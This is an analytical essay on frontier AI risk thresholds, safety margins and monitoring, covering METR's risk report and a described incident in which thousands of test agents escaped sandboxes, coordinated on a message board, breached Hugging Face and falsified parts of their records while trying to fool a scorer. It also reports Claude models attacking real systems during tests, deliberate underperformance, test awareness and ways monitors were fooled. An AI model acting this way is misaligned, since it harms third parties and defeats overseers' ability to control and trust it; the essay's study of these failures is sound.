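| Anthropic | People rely heavily on the model, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge | A published account of its abilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk | For now, mostly inside AI companies |
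| Google | The model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | Periodic assessments of the remaining risk, and more safeguards if it is too high | Release and high-risk internal use, but not further development |
| OpenAI | The model has Astra's level of cyber ability | Safeguards that quickly detect and contain harmful unauthorised actions | Development and release |

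Anthropic's threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. The same model could fall below the threshold at a company that uses it to answer questions and above it at one that lets it write training code. This makes sense because a model needs an opportunity to sabotage anything. For now, Anthropic is mainly concerned that a model might manipulate how its successors are trained, or the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

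The harm Anthropic has in mind is extreme, though, because the sabotage must irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. An agent could break into another company and do real damage that falls far short of that. Anthropic also says that irreversible sabotage would generally be unnoticed. This is plausible for a few altered lines of training code, which engineers can fix once they find them, but less plausible for leaked weights, which nobody can take back.

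Google sets a lower bar. Its level concerns a model that can discover and use details of the setting it runs in and get around basic oversight. The wording "cannot rule out" is cautious, because Google must then show that the model is safe. But Google can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the necessary tendencies, a judgement that depends on how the model behaves in tests. The exemption for further development is a larger gap, because a company could reasonably class a test of an unfinished model as development, and the worst incident so far happened during such a test.

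On September 1, 2026, OpenAI stated that safeguards for a model like Astra must cover severe harm both from malicious people using the model and from the model acting without authorisation. The safeguards against unauthorised action must also apply during development. This rule is the clearest of the three on timing, but only hacking ability triggers it. A model that was only moderately good at hacking but very good at misleading the staff who supervise it would not be covered.

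### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which examined this danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used them. METR organised its findings under "means", "motive" and "opportunity", according to the announcement reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

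METR's main concern was a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusions:

- Agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.
- They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.
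- More robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

On means, METR found that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On motive, it found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

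To test opportunity, METR ran an exercise similar to a nuclear plant's mock attack. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the researcher planned this in private notes, and the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had been able to read them. Because models at the time had to do their hard thinking in writing, METR concluded that they would find it very difficult to do the same thing.

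The report covered only agents intentionally causing harm within an AI company, so it left out customers who misuse a model, thieves who steal one, and harm that nobody intended. METR also gave little weight to tests of a model's tendencies and to staged demonstrations of misalignment, preferring evidence from real incidents and the incentives that training creates. This was probably wise, because models now often suspect they are being tested.

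Assessing a whole company was an improvement over assessing a single model before its release, because the danger depends on all the agents the company runs and on who watches them. The finding about hard tasks also proved accurate less than two months later.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The company uses such tests to learn what its models can do and what safeguards they will need, so it ran the agents with fewer safeguards than its products have. It launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. A research model that OpenAI had never meant to release was behind most of what followed.

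Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents later discussed with one another.

The trouble had started in training in May, when some agents found a way to leave messages for others through a shared internal service, and then a way to reach the internet. An internal team noticed signs of both in late May. On July 4 the agents' activity took the service down. Security staff closed one of the routes and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the messages, but the people leading this work did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

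METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this board and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They got into its systems on July 11, reached dozens of servers over the next few days and took a limited amount of private data.

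Agents then turned to OpenAI's own research network and gained full control of one group of machines. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, and the company took another day to connect it to the break-in. OpenAI says that the agents did not affect its customers' data or its products.

METR inferred that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. They had already worked out how to produce the flags. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, so they looked for ways to understand or fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' search for solutions online, but it agrees that they were mistaken about the check and says their efforts did not improve their scores.

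A serious attack on another company resulted from an attempt to pass a test. A developer that had checked its model only for power-seeking might have found nothing to worry about.

Individual agents also behaved quite differently. Some called the attack unethical and left. Others noted that it was outside their task and carried on. One stopped because it had doubts, then treated another agent's "GO" message as permission. Testing one agent at a time would miss that kind of influence. Developers have mostly worried about whether a model will obey the wrong person, rather than whether it will wrongly obey another copy of itself.

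METR's account has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI to read the records, and METR admits that the AI was often unreliable. In about 7% of the records METR examined, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their actions. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR says that this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

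### What OpenAI had assumed

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on its main training runs and the internal use of its best models, which it judged riskiest because they combined advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It did not monitor every training run and test in which a model used tools, and it left out the ExploitGym runs.

The decision not to monitor the test looks odd by OpenAI's own criteria. The test gave tools to a highly capable model, told it to break into software and removed some of its safeguards. Presumably the work seemed safe because the sandbox was meant to keep the agents away from anything they could damage. If so, the decision not to monitor depended on the sandbox, and when the sandbox failed there was no monitoring either.

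OpenAI had also counted on the agents staying separate. If each agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox, a test of one agent will almost certainly show nothing. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one finds a way out is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^1,200 ≈ 70%

If the agents are isolated from each other, probably one or two will escape. If they can leave each other messages, all 1,200 may soon learn how to escape. These numbers are invented, but the difficulty is the same as with two emergency pumps in one basement, where a calculation that assumes independent failures underestimates the risk.

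Someone at OpenAI had seen the messages and the internet access about six weeks before the attack, much as Tepco had a calculation of the tsunami before it struck. Neither company had a rule that forced a decision once someone had this information. OpenAI has since been writing clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern, who has to respond, and who can stop a run or allow it to restart.

Other developers had left similar gaps. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a set-up mistake had left the models online. Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off, as is usual in such tests.

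One of the four cases happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed a set of tests that turned out to have internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. The larger search is fairly reassuring about how common such incidents are, but the January case shows how long one can go unnoticed when nobody is watching at the time.

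In August, Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed three of the four cases less than three weeks earlier. Both can be true if "guardrails" means those on its products, but then the statement does not cover the tests in which the incidents happened.

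### The response

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). The other reason was evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

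OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. Detectors continuously check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, though this varies a lot between kinds of work.

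Under OpenAI's rule, the system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

An hour would have been plenty in July, when the agents took two to three days to get from their new message board into Hugging Face. It may not be enough for faster models, and OpenAI hopes eventually to shut down the most serious cases automatically. The best thing about the rule is that work pauses when people are unsure what they have seen, whereas before it continued while they tried to understand it.

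The cutoff at GPT-5.6 Sol's ability is more questionable. OpenAI chose it based on what a single model can do, but METR found that the agents together reached goals that none could have reached alone. A large group of slightly weaker agents might be more dangerous than a single strong agent, and the new rule would allow OpenAI to leave that group unmonitored.

### Would the product safeguards have prevented it?

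OpenAI's claim that its product safeguards would have prevented the incident rests on three pieces of evidence, all from tests it ran afterwards:

- With ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold.
- An automatic reviewer that checks a model's actions would have flagged many of the dangerous ones.
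- The monitoring system in place by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The hundredfold reduction is less impressive when many agents are running. In a later OpenAI test that used the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its product safeguards went after forbidden targets 56% of the time. A hundredfold reduction would lower that to 0.56%, or about seven of 1,200 agents, and one may be enough if it can tell the others. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two different tests, but it suggests that the reduction alone would not have prevented the incident.

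The evidence on monitoring is stronger, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, which gave a monitor plenty to find. But it concerns the August system, which differs somewhat from the safeguards OpenAI had in July. OpenAI also used hindsight from the incident to make its monitor better at spotting this sort of behaviour when it reviewed the records, so the monitor would be expected to do well on the same incident.

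An alert also has to reach someone who understands it and can stop the work. OpenAI received warnings from people in May and had an outage in July, but still restarted the tests. An earlier alert would very probably have helped, though the evidence that it would have led to earlier detection is stronger than the evidence that it would have prevented the problem.

A developer cannot measure how well a model hacks while telling it to refuse, so a test like ExploitGym requires removing some product safeguards. Monitoring and strong isolation can stay on because they do not make the model less capable. The useful lesson is which protections a test can keep, and OpenAI's new rules reflect it. OpenAI's claim about its products gives customers some reassurance, but customers were not running the test.

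No outsider has checked the claim, at least not as part of METR's investigation, which excluded OpenAI's planned remedies, the earlier events in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a proper inquiry into causes would need investigators to be able to run the models involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. With that access, they could repeat the July test with July's product safeguards, which would largely settle the matter.

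### When a model suspects a test

Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the later test. It made no attempt on the forbidden targets, and OpenAI calls it the company's most aligned model so far. Training may well have fixed the problem, but Astra may instead have been better at recognising a trap, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

The same doubt applies to any test of a model's tendencies. More capable models have become better at recognising tests, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), and Anthropic found in its investigations that Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 were the most aware of their situation among its recent models.

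In the worst case, a model would always behave well when it suspected a test. If testers run 1,000 independent trials and see no bad behaviour, they can normally be 95% confident that the true rate of bad behaviour is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 900 of those trials, only the other 100 are evidence of its rate of bad behaviour when it doesn't suspect one. The testers can then be 95% confident only that this rate is below about 3%. More trials of the same kind would lower that limit slowly, and more realistic trials are hard to build.

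The real effect is probably smaller, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and then behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity to find cases where the suspicion made a difference. It found that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company says little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a developer needs to know the size of the effect to correct for it.

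Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network but left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code.

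*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems.

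This makes it hard to excuse bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought it was only being tested. A model that can convince itself that real people are simulated might do so in ordinary work too. Järviniemi and colleagues sensibly recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves more suspicion, because a model has an obvious reason to fake it and hardly any reason to fake bad behaviour.

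Newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5 in versions of the same exercise, but the people who run the tests disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI differ over whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested. An improvement due to training should carry over to real work, but one due to test awareness may not.

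A developer can avoid part of the problem by asking what a model could get away with if it tried, instead of whether it would try. In METR's exercise at Anthropic, which took this approach, a person played the misbehaving model, so it did not matter whether any model suspected a test. But the developer then depends heavily on its monitors, and METR reached its reassuring conclusion about them by assuming that models still have to write down their hardest thinking.

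That assumption may not last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that make models possible to monitor and found that many were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported in September that Astra is better at avoiding monitoring, which OpenAI relies on as the second layer of defence if Astra's training fails. Developers would be wise to repeat METR's exercise for each new generation of models, with a stand-in who hides as much of the planning as the newest model could.

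## Safety margins and decisions under doubt

A model that recognises a test, or deliberately does badly on one, may be more dangerous than its score indicates. Developers therefore try to act before a score reaches the level that worries them. The safety margin of a capability threshold is the gap a developer keeps between the ability it measures and the ability at which harm could occur. If a score of 80% on a test marks danger, the developer might strengthen its safeguards at 60%, and the 20-point margin has to be large enough to cover the test's errors.

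Much of the error comes from elicitation. Testers have a few weeks and a limited number of attempts, while attackers may have months. A trick that works once in a thousand attempts has about a 1% chance of working at least once in ten attempts, but a 63% chance in a thousand.

Safety training can also hide an ability from testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, on which OpenAI treats a score of 80% as a warning sign. Astra scored 63%, but it refused many of the questions. Counting the refusals as correct answers raised the score to 90%. The true figure lies between the two, so whether Astra reached the warning level depends on how the refusals are counted.

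Models also improve after a test. The developer keeps training them and builds better tools around them, and users find better ways to prompt them. The safety margin has to be large enough to cover these gains until the next test.

The remaining error arises because tests only approximate the real task. Nobody can ask a model to design a pandemic virus and then check whether it works. OpenAI instead asks its models to predict, for example, how a virus that infects bacteria will mutate over 30 days. A model could do well at this and be useless to a terrorist, or do badly and still be useful to one. Tests can also contain mistakes. In one that OpenAI has now retired, a model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred that there was only one, because the name of a variable in the test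 software included the words "single_true".

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In September 2023 Anthropic set its safety margin at a factor of six in "effective compute", which is roughly the amount of computation a model's training would have taken without any improvements in method. Its tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still that far below the level of concern. Anthropic would repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

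Suppose the danger starts at 600 units of effective compute, so the warning comes at 100. A model tested at 99 units passes, and Anthropic may train it to 396 before testing it again. It then fails the test, at which point the danger level is still about 1.5 times its effective compute.

That factor of 1.5 had to cover both the time the tests took and any abilities that Anthropic's testers had missed but an attacker could draw out. If an attacker stole the model and had techniques equivalent to doubling its effective compute, the model at 396 units would perform like one at 792, well past the danger level. The policy's definition of a dangerous model partly addressed this problem by including abilities that someone could add for less than 1% of the cost of training.

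After a warning, Anthropic would pause training unless the next level of protection for the weights was ready. During the pause, it would work out whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write new tests and revise the policy, with its board's approval, before resuming training. If the model had already passed the real threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them.

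To show that a buffer is sixfold, however, a developer has to know what a dangerous model would score and how scores rise with compute. No dangerous model existed to test. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew. Smooth growth makes sudden overshoots less likely, but it is little help if a company doesn't know what level of ability is dangerous.

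At least one outside reader also found the buffer unclear. Commenting in *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, the reader guessed that the company's "yellow line" tests were the ones meant to sit sixfold below its "red line", but was not sure.

Anthropic found and disclosed other lapses in the same review. It had finished its latest tests three days late, and some of them lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The missing techniques seem the more serious lapse, because step-by-step reasoning can change a score much more than three days of progress would.

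The October 2024 policy dropped the sixfold figure. Anthropic kept the fourfold increase as one trigger for full testing, and replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. It argued that a longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. That is a reasonable trade, but the margin then has to cover more progress. If such improvements amount to a factor of 1.5 every three months, they compound to 2.25 over six.

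Anthropic replaced the number with a requirement to argue that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques. For this argument, the company had to identify the most likely and most serious threats and test versions of the model without safety training, using the resources a realistic attacker would have. It also had to forecast informally how results would change before the next round of testing. Anthropic said it left headroom in case someone stole or fine-tuned the model in the following months, though it called this effect very difficult to estimate.

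The new approach was more honest, because Anthropic had never been able to measure the old buffer. But if a safety margin isn't stated as a number, a company can shrink it without anyone else noticing, and perhaps without realizing it has done so.

### Google's alert thresholds

Google uses a safety margin but does not publish its size. For each critical capability level, it defines an "alert threshold", which can draw on test results, expert opinion and other evidence. The alert should warn Google when a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

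Google fully assesses a new model before first releasing it. It does the same for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. The time between assessments therefore varies, and so does the amount of progress the alert has to cover. Google can test more often or adjust the alerts if progress makes its buffer too small.

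Google can also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it. It first assesses how close the model is to the critical level. If it finds that the model is still far away and that the risks are acceptable, it may update the threshold as part of its response.

Moving an alert after a model sets it off is sometimes the right thing to do. Suppose Google sets an alert at 50% on a set of hacking exercises, a model scores 55%, and experts then find that it solved only the easy ones. If the alert stayed at 50%, it would go off for every later model and staff would learn to ignore it. But a team that wants to release a model on schedule has a reason to judge the exercises easy. Anthropic's 2023 policy reduced this risk somewhat by requiring a pause and a revised policy before such a change, while Google's framework requires neither. Google could fix most of the problem by publishing the old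 alert, the new one and the reason for the change.

Google is also more cautious about some dangers than others. It says its tests for misuse have to be conservative because other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing them. For AI research, it doubts that any other group will put in significantly more effort than Google does, so it may judge a model partly by how much the model has already sped up Google's own work.

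The distinction is sensible because a company that employs thousands of people to improve AI, and gives them its best models, is running a larger elicitation exercise than any test team could. The weakness is that staff may need months to learn how to use a new model well, and until then the speed of their work reflects what the model has done so far rather than what it could do. Google also allows for ordinary tests of research ability, and it will probably need them to get an early warning.

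### Acting as though the threshold has been crossed

Safety margins help only if a developer acts when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required the company to treat a model as having passed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. The company would then apply the stronger safeguards and check whether the model needed the next level up as well.

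The reasoning is a comparison of two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the model really is over the threshold, *C* the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and *H* the harm to expect if the developer wrongly leaves them out. If the safeguards prevent that harm, they are worth having whenever

p × H > C, or p > C/H

A developer should not wait for proof of danger before adopting safeguards. If the harm would be a thousand times as great as the burden of the safeguards, even a 0.1% chance of it is enough to justify them.

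When developers say they "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold, they don't say how large a probability they have in mind. The phrase could describe a 30% chance or a 1% chance. Anthropic's test, that a model must be "unlikely" to reach the threshold, is only slightly more definite.

Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not yet determined whether the model needed the standard. The paper explains that Anthropic had begun preparing earlier because it saw an increasing risk that models in the near future would require these protections, although the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not.

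Acting early gave Anthropic a chance to practise using its security measures and find any problems before the protection was essential. The more than 100 measures included a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. Weights are very large files, so slowing their transfer makes a thief easier to catch, but it can also disrupt ordinary work. Anthropic said that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

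The company still had to rule out the next level, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, yet its policy in May 2025 did not publicly define it. Anthropic did make that promise, but it still had something to test against, because in March 2025 it had clarified which levels of ability would require more than ASL-3. It had not publicly described the safeguards those levels would require.

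OpenAI took the same approach to biology two months later. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* treated ChatGPT agent, a product that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. An OpenAI employee told Fortune (2025) that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". In *Risky Business*, NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a model for other developers.

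In cybersecurity, OpenAI at first ruled out that its coding models had reached the High threshold. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* and the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* both describe their models as very capable in this field but below High. In February 2026, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* explained that OpenAI was treating its new coding model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold.

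The announcement left out this doubt. Fortune (2026) quotes a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. A reader of the post would think that OpenAI had measured the ability, when it had only failed to rule it out.

### Astra, from doubt to finding

Astra is the fullest example of the rule because, in its case, the doubt ended in a finding. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached only the night before.

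OpenAI paused only the internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection for the weights. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, it also told the White House that it would delay the release. The rule gave the company time to gather evidence under better protection than before.

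The most striking early result, Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, turned out to be unreliable. ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is given a description of each flaw and its official fix, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. Astra got the same score even at its lowest setting for reasoning effort, but the flaws were old enough to have appeared in its training data. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one recalled from training.

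OpenAI therefore built a replacement test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far less text. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks. Contamination had inflated the first score but was not the main reason for Astra's success.

Other tests pointed the same way:

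| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out what privately written programs do without seeing their source code | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| CyScenarioBench, run by Irregular | Complete long attacks, succeeding at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

All these tests show a large improvement, but none has a score at which a model becomes Critical. The definition of Critical concerns unknown flaws in well-defended real systems, so OpenAI also tested Astra on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The model had their source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Human experts monitored the work for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas.

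After 29 hours, Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran its own code on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

OpenAI could measure that the attacks worked, how long they took and how little help Astra had, but whether they met the Critical level was a judgment. The definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", while the two expert trials covered only one browser and one operating system. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, Astra found serious new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two accounts are compatible if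 "hardened" means something different in each, or if Irregular gave the model less time or help. OpenAI did not specify in its September 1 announcement which part of the definition Astra met, although most of the evidence concerns previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI treated Astra as above High, though a company eager to release the model could have used Irregular's result to argue that it was still only High. That decision was probably right, because OpenAI's tests show the least a model can do, and attackers might get more out of the model.

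The decision to release Astra two days later also rested on judgement, because the framework sets no threshold for whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI based its decision on an internal report and published only a summary, because the full version might help attackers. Outsiders can therefore examine the evidence that Astra is dangerous in much more detail than the evidence that its safeguards are adequate.

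### What caution costs

OpenAI at first reserved Astra's most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers, and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI's own figures show how much less Astra could do for everyone else. One common defensive task is to write a small working attack that proves a flaw is real, so that engineers know which flaws to fix first. Astra completed 92% of these tasks with Daybreak Blue and 2.4% without it. For authorised mock attacks, the figures were 77% and 7%.

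Vetting should reduce this burden for a bank with its own security department, but it helps less for a volunteer who maintains popular free software and has never heard of the programme. According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their security weaknesses while AI-fuelled attacks were increasing. An unnecessary restriction in cybersecurity can therefore make people less safe, so *C* in the calculation above includes some of the same kind of harm as *H*.

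The safeguards also interrupt people whose work is unrelated to hacking. OpenAI warned that its monitors might pause or stop long-running tasks by mistake. A ChatGPT customer may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the company's API stops.

The share of harmless requests that safeguards block is easier to estimate in biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's safeguards with a mixture of requests. They refused 82.9% of those that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

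If ten of 10,000 biology requests were harmful, moving from the older safeguards to the newer ones would stop one or two more of the harmful requests and about 370 more of the harmless ones. That could easily be worthwhile if one of the ten came from somebody building a weapon, since most of the people refused would lose only a little time. The example probably overstates the increase in mistaken refusals, because in OpenAI's own tests the share of harmless biology requests that Astra accepted fell by only about one percentage point. But harmful requests are so rare that even a small rise in the rate of mistaken refusals affects many more people than the safeguards are aimed at.

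### When every model gets the same label

If a rule assigns a risk level to every model for which that level can't be ruled out, the label becomes less informative as ruling it out gets harder. In August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna and treated both as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. The same update gave free users a new default model. The High label, which had started thirteen months earlier as a warning about an exceptional product, now applied to models for everyday use.

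This is partly because developers use tests that are easier than the real task, so a model reaches the top of the scale before anyone knows whether it can do the task itself. OpenAI has retired the tests it used for the High level in cybersecurity because its models had become too good at them. It thinks its models may also have become too good at two of its four tests for the High level in biology. Once that happens, a developer can no longer rule out that the model has reached the threshold, but it has not shown that the model is dangerous either.

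The doubt can then last indefinitely. Anthropic accepted in a footnote to its 2024 policy that a model might go for a substantial period without being demonstrably close to a threshold or safely below it. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology "precautionarily", as it had ChatGPT agent more than a year earlier, and said that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion. The company has little reason to hurry those studies, because if they showed that the model was harmless, it would have to defend removing safeguards that it had already built and that most customers never notice.

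The rule still works as an instruction to the developer, because a model treated as High gets the safeguards for that level whether or not it needs them. For biological weapons, that is arguably the right default for any leading model. But the label is now less useful to outsiders, who can no longer use it to tell models apart.

Outsiders learn more when a developer rules out a threshold than when it assigns another precautionary High. OpenAI judged that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. Such findings need stronger evidence than a precautionary High, because a mistake would leave safeguards out. OpenAI set the warning levels for its new tests of Critical biology partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and calls those levels preliminary. It also found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when researchers pushed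 it to. OpenAI has not reported that Astra did so on its own in these tests, but a low score is weaker evidence when a model has that ability.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold it used at the time for AI research, but added that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. The policy Anthropic introduced later that month extends this approach to reports on overall risk every three to six months, according to a summary titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

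A specific written account of the risk is more useful than a label that every new model receives. Developers could also make the label more useful by publishing how likely they think it is that a model is over the threshold, what evidence would settle the question, and when they will reassess it. For example, outsiders could check a statement such as "We put this at about 20% and expect a laboratory study to settle it by March."

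None of this would restore the warning in cybersecurity, because Astra is already at Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. A model far better than Astra at breaking into protected systems would get the same label, and only OpenAI's judgement of which safeguards are sufficient would distinguish the two.

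## How developers justify where the bound lies

OpenAI alone judges which safeguards are good enough for a Critical model, so outsiders have reason to ask what such judgements are based on. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a developer making a safety case must show that it followed its own framework and also justify the framework itself. That includes justifying its choice of capability thresholds by explaining why a model below them is safe enough to release.

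Developers usually scatter their reasons for choosing a bound across frameworks, system cards and changelogs. They rely variously on expert judgement, probability estimates, experiments with people, comparisons with other models, and cost.

### Expert judgement

Most thresholds rest on expert opinion. Developers assume that experts can tell a realistic route to disaster from a fanciful one, and they set the threshold at the ability that experts think attackers mainly lack. Anthropic reasoned this way about novel weapons, because it believes the main obstacle is a shortage of top specialists. It used similar reasoning when it left out insiders, ranking jailbreaks above theft without giving a probability for either.

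Expert judgment is often the best evidence available. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted biological attacks to count, and someone who has trained students in a laboratory knows where beginners go wrong.

But experts can be badly wrong about how often beginners succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists and skilled forecasters expected 12% of beginners in a laboratory trial to finish the core tasks using the internet, and 27% using AI models as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The researchers had also expected beginners to find it hard to grow cells without a teacher, yet more than half managed it.

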